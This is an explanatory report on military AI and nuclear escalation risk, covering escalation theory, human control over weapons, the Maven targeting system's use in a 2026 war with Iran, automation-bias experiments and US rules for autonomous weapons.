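# Military AI, escalation risk and human control over nuclear use

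## The claim that escalation risk rises with autonomy

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, suggesting targets, steering drones and finding ways into enemy networks. All nine states with nuclear weapons are investing in military AI while modernising their nuclear forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Just over half of the nine have said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the US and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. Most military AI is used for tasks far removed from that decision, but much of the debate is about whether it could still help cause a nuclear war.

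Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Many analysts hold that the risk of unwanted escalation grows as AI systems act with less human approval, and as armed forces connect them more closely to one another and to nuclear forces. One can set the claim out as an ordering of six uses, from the least risky to the most:

1. intelligence analysis, in which software sorts images, signals and text;
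2. decision support, in which software recommends options to a human who makes the decision;
3. autonomous weapons and uncrewed vehicles;
4. cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer networks and the defence of them;
5. battle management, which matches what sensors detect to weapons and orders across a whole force;
6. nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the orders.

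The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, defines escalation risk as both the probability and the consequence of an enemy responding with more intense force or a wider confrontation. Nuclear command is last in the list mainly because of the consequence. Nobody has shown that failures there are more probable than failures elsewhere.

### Kahn's escalation ladder

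The six uses of AI on the list are capabilities that a force has every day, in peace or war. They differ from the rungs of the escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, which are things a state might do in a crisis. Kahn's ladder describes a superpower confrontation in 44 rungs, divided by six thresholds into seven groups. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) traced the climb from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its total arsenal to cause as much destruction as it can. Any of the six uses of AI might play a part on any rung. For example, an image classifier, at the bottom of the list of uses, could contribute to an event near the top of the ladder.

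Kahn thought that a state could step onto the ladder and then stop climbing. In 1960 he had written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but according to Prospect magazine, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. In passages from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, he calls the ladder a convenient list of a strategist's options and says that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. He also warned against treating the ladder as a rigid template (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). Strategists still use it, and Kenneth Payne has used it to grade the moves of AI language models in simulated nuclear crises.

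The ladder metaphor has faults that matter for AI. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation for the US Air Force, objects that real conflicts can worsen in many directions at once, and that people will disagree about which of two steps is higher, such as the first conventional bombing of a city or the first gas attack on a military target. It also objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder", because climbing takes purpose, whereas a conflict can escalate when nobody means it to. The study prefers the image of people crossing the face of a treacherous ravine, with the worst war at the bottom. That image suits the concern about military AI better, because most of that concern is about wars that grow without anyone choosing a larger war.

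### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Whether an act is escalatory depends on how each side perceives it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for only practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in the conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation. RAND's researchers conclude that escalation thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, and that governments often do not know their own thresholds until someone crosses them.

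A conflict can cross a threshold through deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation. Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly raises the intensity or widens the scope of a conflict because it expects to gain. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of crippling the British war economy. Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor does something deliberately but does not foresee its effect on the opponent. In late 1950 United Nations forces dismissed the possibility that China would intervene in Korea and drove into the North, after which China intervened. Accidental escalation results from an error, malfunction or unauthorised act that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin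 the Blitz.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because leaders cannot weigh the consequences of a choice they do not realise they are making. They need to know where the other side's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and practised crews. The remedies can also conflict. For example, keeping forces ready in order to deter an enemy can lead to more accidents.

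One AI system could contribute to all three kinds of escalation. If a navy fields software that is good at finding submarines, its government might be tempted to attack an opponent's missile submarines, the opponent might feel threatened by patrols that the navy regards as routine, or the software might mistake one vessel for another. Some of the most worrying cases combine these kinds. For example, an AI system might falsely report an attack, and a government might strike back. *Dangerous Thresholds* remarks that deliberate retaliation for an attack that never happened resembles an accident in some ways.

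Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts on AI and national security, has only two categories of escalation instead of three, intentional and unintentional. Unintentional escalation covers whatever a state did not intend or did not anticipate. Two categories are simpler to agree on, but they put a misjudged patrol and a software fault under the same heading.

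### Autonomy, integration and the loop

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each step. The term applies more to individual functions than to whole machines. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) object to calling a system autonomous when only some of its functions are, and they ask speakers to specify which functions they mean and within what limits. A drone might fly itself home after losing its radio link but still need an order to release a bomb.

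Integration is how closely a system connects to other sensors, weapons and command systems, so that its outputs become their inputs. Autonomy and integration can vary separately. A simple sea mine acts without human approval once a crew has laid it, but it connects to nothing. A program that labels objects on a radar screen takes no action itself, but if its labels go straight into an air-defence network and a national warning centre, one wrong label can mislead many people within seconds. The Brookings glossary calls the extreme case an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version, a fault or a design choice starts a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. An isolated system is very unlikely to start such a chain reaction, even if it is highly autonomous.

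People usually describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system needs human approval for each action. A human on the loop supervises the system and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no role once the system is switched on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) applies these terms to US policy on autonomous weapons.

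The crew of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system can be in the loop, on the loop or out of it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. Patriot has no third mode, but a crew can still end up out of the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist to conclude that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated, because its operator does not know when to doubt the computer. Even good crews struggle with what one general described to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", because people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always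 right.

The general was asking because Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The second case shows how hard terms like "in the loop" are to apply in practice, because a human gave the order that released the weapon without knowing, or without remembering, that it would. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile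 and hit the F-18.

Hawley traces part of the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which derived from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s that was meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Near-total automation was reasonable there. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where the same logic was too brittle. Yet a crew cannot approve every shot by hand, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a human to take part in each step. The degree of autonomy that a force can safely accept depends on the setting, and sometimes the enemy's weapon determines it.

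### Deterrence and the fear of losing it

Deterrence means convincing an opponent that an act would do it more harm than good. A state can threaten punishment or have defences good enough to make the act fail. Between nuclear-armed states the punishment is nuclear retaliation, and the threat is credible only if the weapons needed to retaliate would survive an attack.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States seek it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on land and protecting the command systems that would transmit the order to retaliate. When both sides have it, neither has much reason to strike first. Analysts call this strategic stability.

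Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, and they need not be nuclear. Accurate conventional missiles, guided by good enough intelligence, might destroy a mobile launcher or a command post. According to SIPRI, the main danger of autonomy in conventional weapons is that if AI makes hidden forces easier to find, a state may fear for its second-strike capability and fire first in a crisis while it still can. The fear is enough even if the opponent could not carry out the attack. In the same paper, SIPRI judges that large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but that smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

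Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. It protects weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy, but it means acting on a warning that may be false. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this within minutes. France does not, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Leaders in Moscow or Washington would therefore have much less time to discover the same software error than leaders in Paris or Delhi.

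### How analysts rank the uses

The terms explain why nuclear command comes last in the ordering, but they do not settle how to rank the other five uses or how far apart any of them are. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for the same US–China dialogue as the Brookings glossary, Melanie Sisson proposes a model of how an AI-related crisis unfolds and then asks how governments might decide which causes to tackle first.

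Her model has four phases. In the initiation phase, something goes wrong or someone does something provocative. The technical causes are identifiable errors in the AI model, unidentifiable errors, and distorted signals from the natural world. The human causes are disruptive or destructive uses of AI, whether intentional, accidental or unauthorized. In the action phase, other states see a military platform's behavior, often without knowing what caused it. The effect phase is the damage to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state repairs the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it responds with AI-enabled platforms, it creates a new opportunity for failure or provocation, and the cycle can begin again at a higher level of violence.

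Sisson then gives three methods of ranking. The first is the standard formula for risk, probability multiplied by seriousness. The second is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which a category of AI could cause a crisis. The third is to rank by how mature the technology is, so that governments deal first with whatever is closest to deployment.

She acknowledges that the first method is weak because there is no widely accepted analytical way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure in nuclear command would do 10,000 times as much harm as a failure in battle management. Nuclear command is then the greater risk if its failures are more than one ten-thousandth as probable. Nobody can measure either probability, so ranking the two risks requires guessing the ratio between them. Kahn faced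 the same problem in 1965, when he wrote of nuclear crises that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong".

The other methods avoid the probabilities but have gaps. Nobody can foresee every scenario, and predictions of maturity need constant revision. These methods also may not produce the ranking that opened this section. A count of scenarios might put intelligence analysis near the top, since its products feed nearly every other activity. A ranking by maturity would favour technologies already in service, and many forces already use analysis software. Sisson sees no basis for more confidence in one method than in another. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, agrees that probability cannot be calculated without data on real military failures. He finds maturity the most workable criterion, though it could miss an immature technology that suddenly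 comes into use, so he would focus on near-term systems while monitoring emerging ones. Scenario work has begun at SIPRI, which brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, to work through three scenarios and ask whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones.

Sun's more useful point may be that each domain needs its own form of human control. He argues that nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations should keep a human in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics could eventually run with the human out of the loop, provided that people can verify the systems and trace what they did. Annett and Giordano similarly allow more latitude for gathering intelligence but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. Sun's standard for nuclear command is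 looser than it looks, because a human in the loop must approve a launch, whereas a human on the loop has to notice one in time to stop it. He adds that many systems with a nominal human in or on the loop reduce that person's role to formal approval. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that governments generally agree that humans should control nuclear decisions but have no consensus on what that means.

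A deeper problem with any ranking is that the uses affect one another. SIPRI's 2025 paper argues that AI outside nuclear systems changes the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Such AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide and shape what they believe about an opponent's intentions. Because conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, missiles and bases, a conventional operation can also look like an attack on a nuclear deterrent. On this account, decision support endangers human control more by degrading the information and cutting the time that human judgement depends on than by removing the human. A use with little autonomy may therefore matter a great deal if its output reaches a president during a missile alert, while an autonomous patrol boat in undisputed waters may matter very little.

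An old objection to blaming the technology is that weapons escalate a conflict only when people use them. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls this almost axiomatic, but adds that anything that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. Speed is a large part of what armed forces want from AI.

The ordering is a judgement and a reasonable starting point, but it may not hold for a particular system, country or crisis.

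### Four questions to ask of each use

Four questions allow a more exact comparison than the name of a category does.

1. What does the system do without approval? The answer should name functions, since the same system may classify objects on its own and fire only on command. It should also describe what the crew actually does, which may differ from what the manual prescribes.

2. What is it connected to? An error in an isolated system stays local. An error that passes automatically into other systems can spread before anyone traces its source, and two systems that draw on the same faulty data may appear to confirm each other.

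3. How long does a human have to check it? An analyst may have days to compare a report with other sources, and a missile-defence crew much less than that. The useful measure is the time left after the warning has reached the right person, and it is worth little if that person has no independent information to check against.

4. How near does it stand to nuclear forces? A system may be part of NC3, may supply it with information, or may be able to find or damage an opponent's nuclear weapons. The opponent's opinion counts here as much as the owner's. A navy may regard its submarine-tracking drones as purely conventional, but a government whose deterrent is at sea has little reason to agree.

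## Intelligence analysis and decision support

Intelligence analysis and decision support increasingly run on the same software. The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts sort drone footage. The system now also ranks targets and suggests which unit should strike them. A human still orders the strike, so the software affects escalation by changing what people believe and how quickly they act on it.

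### From a sensor to an order

When a reconnaissance drone films a truck parked beside a warehouse, probably nobody is watching, because armed forces collect far more images than their analysts can review. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one commercial company's satellites.

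A computer-vision model, trained on labelled images to recognise objects, scans imagery before an analyst reviews it. The model might draw a box around a truck on the analyst's screen and label it a missile launcher. These models typically give each label a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a detection counts. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer launchers but mistakes more delivery trucks for them.

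The next step is fusion. The system places the detection on a map with everything else it has about the area, such as radar tracks and intercepted communications. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Fusion also uses older records. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of possible enemy locations, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. If the warehouse's entry is ten years old, the system combines a new image with outdated information.

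An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and can write and reason. Users can ask it questions in plain language, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections or help an analyst interpret an enemy's intentions.

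SIPRI divides decision support into describing, predicting and prescribing. "There is a launcher by the warehouse" is a description, "it will fire tonight" is a prediction, and "strike it with these two aircraft" is a prescription. Software can do well at predictions that rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. SIPRI is much less confident in predictions about intentions or national resolve, which leaders most need to know in a crisis.

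Finally, people approve the target. In the American process, officers nominate it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, signs off. By then, several people and programs have handled the information about the truck, and they may not have passed on the uncertainty in the original label.

### The systems in use

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official's remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Its largest test so far has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the White House's count of more than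 13,000 targets in 38 days. After each strike the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

At the start of the war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon barred the company and turned to other suppliers. The dispute shows how much these tools depend on commercial products, but changing suppliers does not change the process that leads from sensor data to an order.

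Israel used two systems of its own in Gaza. The Gospel selects buildings and other structures, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. Vision of Humanity reports that Lavender's database held 37,000 potential targets at one point, and that an analyst assessed each recommendation before a more senior intelligence officer could confirm the strike. The Israeli military also used Maven in the Iran war, according to five people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Washington Post. Ukraine uses Delta and other systems to combine battlefield reports.

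Much less is public about China. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. This is enough to show that the United States is not alone in experimenting with decision support, but not enough to compare the two countries' systems or their rules for approving a target.

### When the system works

Decision support could contribute to a nuclear crisis even if it makes no mistakes. If software becomes good at finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images, or submarines from underwater sound, the state that owns them may fear losing its second-strike capability and be tempted to fire first. Even if it only disperses the weapons to protect them, its opponent could see this as preparation to fire.

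SIPRI points out that better conventional systems may also embolden the state doing the tracking to attack the nuclear weapons it has found. If each government knows the other is tempted to attack, waiting looks more dangerous to both. Long before any crisis, a state that feels exposed may build more weapons or widen the conditions under which it would use them. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced US conventional forces probably explains part of China's nuclear build-up.

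All this assumes that the tracking works well enough, which there are good reasons to doubt. An attacker that hopes to escape retaliation has to find nearly every weapon at the same time. If it has a probability *p* of knowing where any one launcher is, and we assume for simplicity that the launchers are independent, the probability of knowing where all *n* of them are is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 90% and 50 launchers, this is about 0.5%, and on average five launchers remain unlocated. With ten launchers it is about 35%. Real failures are not independent, since one bank of cloud can hide a whole unit, but the calculation shows why small arsenals are more vulnerable. The attacker must also destroy the weapons it finds, and many targets are hardened or widely dispersed.

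False alarms are a separate difficulty. Suppose a hypothetical region has a million vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. A model that catches 90% of the launchers and mislabels one in a thousand other vehicles would flag 45 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary vehicles, so more than 95% of its alarms would be wrong. Other intelligence could rule out some of the false alarms, but the opponent can add decoys, and a launcher can drive away while analysts are still checking.

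Reported accuracy in the field is much lower than in this example. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, and few governments can have that many pictures of an opponent's launchers in their wartime hiding places.

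Submarines are even harder to find. NATO members already use AI to scan millions of square miles of ocean several times a day for tankers transferring fuel illegally, according to The Decoder, but tankers float on the surface, where satellites can see them. A deeply submerged submarine is almost invisible to cameras and radar, so its pursuers depend mainly on sound, and software can only sort the sounds that a sensor was close enough to pick up.

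These doubts may not reassure the government whose missiles could be targeted, because it cannot test its opponent's software. They also do not protect against an attacker that trusts its own exercise results too much. On present evidence, the fear of AI tracking looks like a more immediate danger than a successful disarming strike, at least between states with large arsenals.

### When the system errs, or people trust it too much

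The second route to escalation starts with a mistake. An analysis tool might label a routine convoy as nuclear missiles leaving their base, and a commander might respond by putting forces on alert. The wording or layout of an assessment can also push readers towards an alarming conclusion, even when the software makes no recommendation.

The best-documented recent targeting error is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. Death counts range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years. According to the New York Times (2026), a US military investigation preliminarily found that officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

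It is still unclear whether AI contributed. Maven suggested and ranked targets while the US military planned the campaign, but no public evidence shows that it proposed the school as a target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Other officials attributed the strike to human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

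Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes. If they are right, Minab was close to the opposite of over-trust in a machine, because people in a hurry ignored a correct warning from the software. The software may still have contributed to the hurry, since a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs a list that long. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

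An older case shows a different failure. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home; two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven detected the vehicle accurately, but deciding that it was a threat was a separate judgement, and there is no sign that the software made it.

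Both strikes show how an error gets through a process that includes human approval. The same error could have much larger consequences if the target belonged to a nuclear-armed state. Neither strike is evidence that AI has caused escalation, because the United States was already at war with Iran and the 2019 raid was against a group with no state to retaliate.

### Experiments on automation bias

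Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from software that deserves more trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) was the largest early test of automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human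 analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

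Switching measures reliance, though, and reliance is sometimes sensible. Some of the advice was right, and participants had good reason to consider advice from any source because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

A newer experiment separates good reliance on AI from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when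 the researchers described the source as well tested, but this description made little difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. This figure deserves caution because the number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The calculation therefore appears to include many rounds in which a participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

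Other evidence suggests that people under-use good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a civilian experiment in which people answered questions with an AI partner, reports that participants missed useful help on 3.9% of opportunities and followed misleading help on 1.7%. It also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common across many settings, and a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion.

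The West Point results are encouraging, but the participants were cadets, mostly in their early twenties, who took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. They were better at the task than the public to begin with, although the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The experiment could not test errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on mid-career and senior officers, who are more likely to approve a target or advise a head of government.

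Earlier research cited in the same paper found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This can offset much of the benefit of better software. In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of its outputs are errors that get through. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of its mistakes, 1.6% of its outputs are still errors that get through. The tool makes one fifth as many mistakes, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth.

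### How long does each decision get?

Even a careful reviewer needs time to check a recommendation. If *N* recommendations arrive in an hour and *R* people split them, they have an average of 3,600 × *R* ÷ *N* seconds to check each one.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the corps could match the performance of the most efficient American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people doing nothing but review would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to examine each one. A single commander approving everything would have 3.6 seconds. The older staff of 2,000 could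 have given each decision two hours, though many of them were doing work that software now does.

The figure of 1,000 an hour is a goal, and the pace at the start of the Iran war was much slower. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, one approver would have 86 seconds for each target, while 20 reviewers splitting the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes. The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public. Much of the work was also done earlier, since the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists. But three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that some older targets may not have been checked again.

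Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Unless the staff grows too, this increase would cut the time that the 20 round-the-clock reviewers have for each target from 29 minutes to less than six.

The US military says people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, in March 2026, adding that AI tools reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. His statement about who decides is compatible with the arithmetic, which concerns how much that person can know before deciding. Manson worries that commanders will keep the final call but become less able to cross-check it.

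Lavender shows the limits of such calculations. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to consider each of its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues judge that this was probably incorrect, and that the real issue was the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in 39 days. A force with enough staff can make time for review if it chooses to, but more time will not help much if its rules allow weak evidence.

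### Compared with what?

Defenders of these tools object that critics compare them with a perfect analyst, when unaided humans also misread evidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The Belgrade bombing, which did not involve AI, hit the embassy of a nuclear-armed state.

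In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. On this account, the passengers would have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

People using AI tools should be compared with people working without them, but there is little evidence for that comparison. Investigators would need to know how often each group makes serious errors on similar targets and at a similar pace. Shabibi's analysis of early military AI in Somalia found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, though the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms there remains classified. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without checks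 on the effects of AI-assisted operations, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse. Cohen reported that by early July the military had still not ordered the third stage of its standard damage assessment after Minab. A US official replied that the separate investigation took its place.

Support tools might also give leaders more time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an American general who said AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a president who received a report 20 minutes sooner could use that time to ask for a second source or call the other side. Better analysis could also calm a crisis by showing that an opponent's missiles had not moved.

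Whether this happens depends on what a force does with the time it saves. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces are using targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The Iran campaign fits that description. By July, according to press reports, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. A commander could instead set a minimum review time and accept fewer strikes, but will face strong pressure not to during a war.

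### The four questions

Maven detects and labels objects, combines data and ranks targets without a human approving each step, but a human orders the strike. The automatic steps still influence the outcome, because a commander is unlikely to ask about an object that Maven never marked with a yellow box.

Maven is connected to a great deal, and to more each year. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Moving data between separate systems was slow and caused errors, but a disagreement between two of them could also alert an analyst that something was wrong. With one shared picture, analysts have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

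The time a human has to check an AI system's output depends on the target. It may be months for a fixed site on a prepared list, but minutes for a moving launcher. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a small staff about one minute per decision. Besides time, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the output.

AI decision support was far removed from nuclear forces in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. But US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets there. In a war with China or Russia, some of the equivalent sites might also serve nuclear forces, and a system that ranked targets by military value alone could put those sites near the top of its list.

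## Autonomous weapons and uncrewed vehicles

A human orders every strike that Maven helps to plan, but an autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further approval. Most uncrewed vehicles are not autonomous weapons, because some are unarmed and human pilots control most armed drones remotely. Uncrewed vehicles still matter for escalation, because a government may send one where it would not send a crew, and an opponent may be more willing to shoot at it.

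### What happens after activation

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. An autonomous one searches the area with a camera, radar or other sensor, classifies what it detects (as a tank or a tractor, for example), selects a target, and engages it.

Before launch, a commander can limit a drone's area of operation, flying time and types of target. After launch, an operator with a working radio link may be able to recall the drone, correct an object's label, veto a target or break off the final dive. If jamming or distance cuts the link, only the limits set before launch still apply.

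Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals, and its behaviour is fairly predictable. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that weapons built on modern machine learning need separate rules. A drone that recognises vehicles by sight can attack many more kinds of target than the Harpy, but its makers cannot list in advance every scene that would fool it.

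### The American rules

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. International forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

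The directive requires that people be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, and what is appropriate can vary. It does not require a human in the loop. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out.

Its main safeguard is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. Tests must give confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for input. A substantial change to the algorithm, mission or environment can require a new review.

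Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive weapons that fire at objects under an operator's supervision, including those that protect uncrewed vessels. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

For escalation, the larger gap may be in the definition of failure. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. A weapon that hits its intended target could therefore pass every test and still cross an opponent's threshold for escalation. The review is better suited to preventing accidental escalation than inadvertent escalation.

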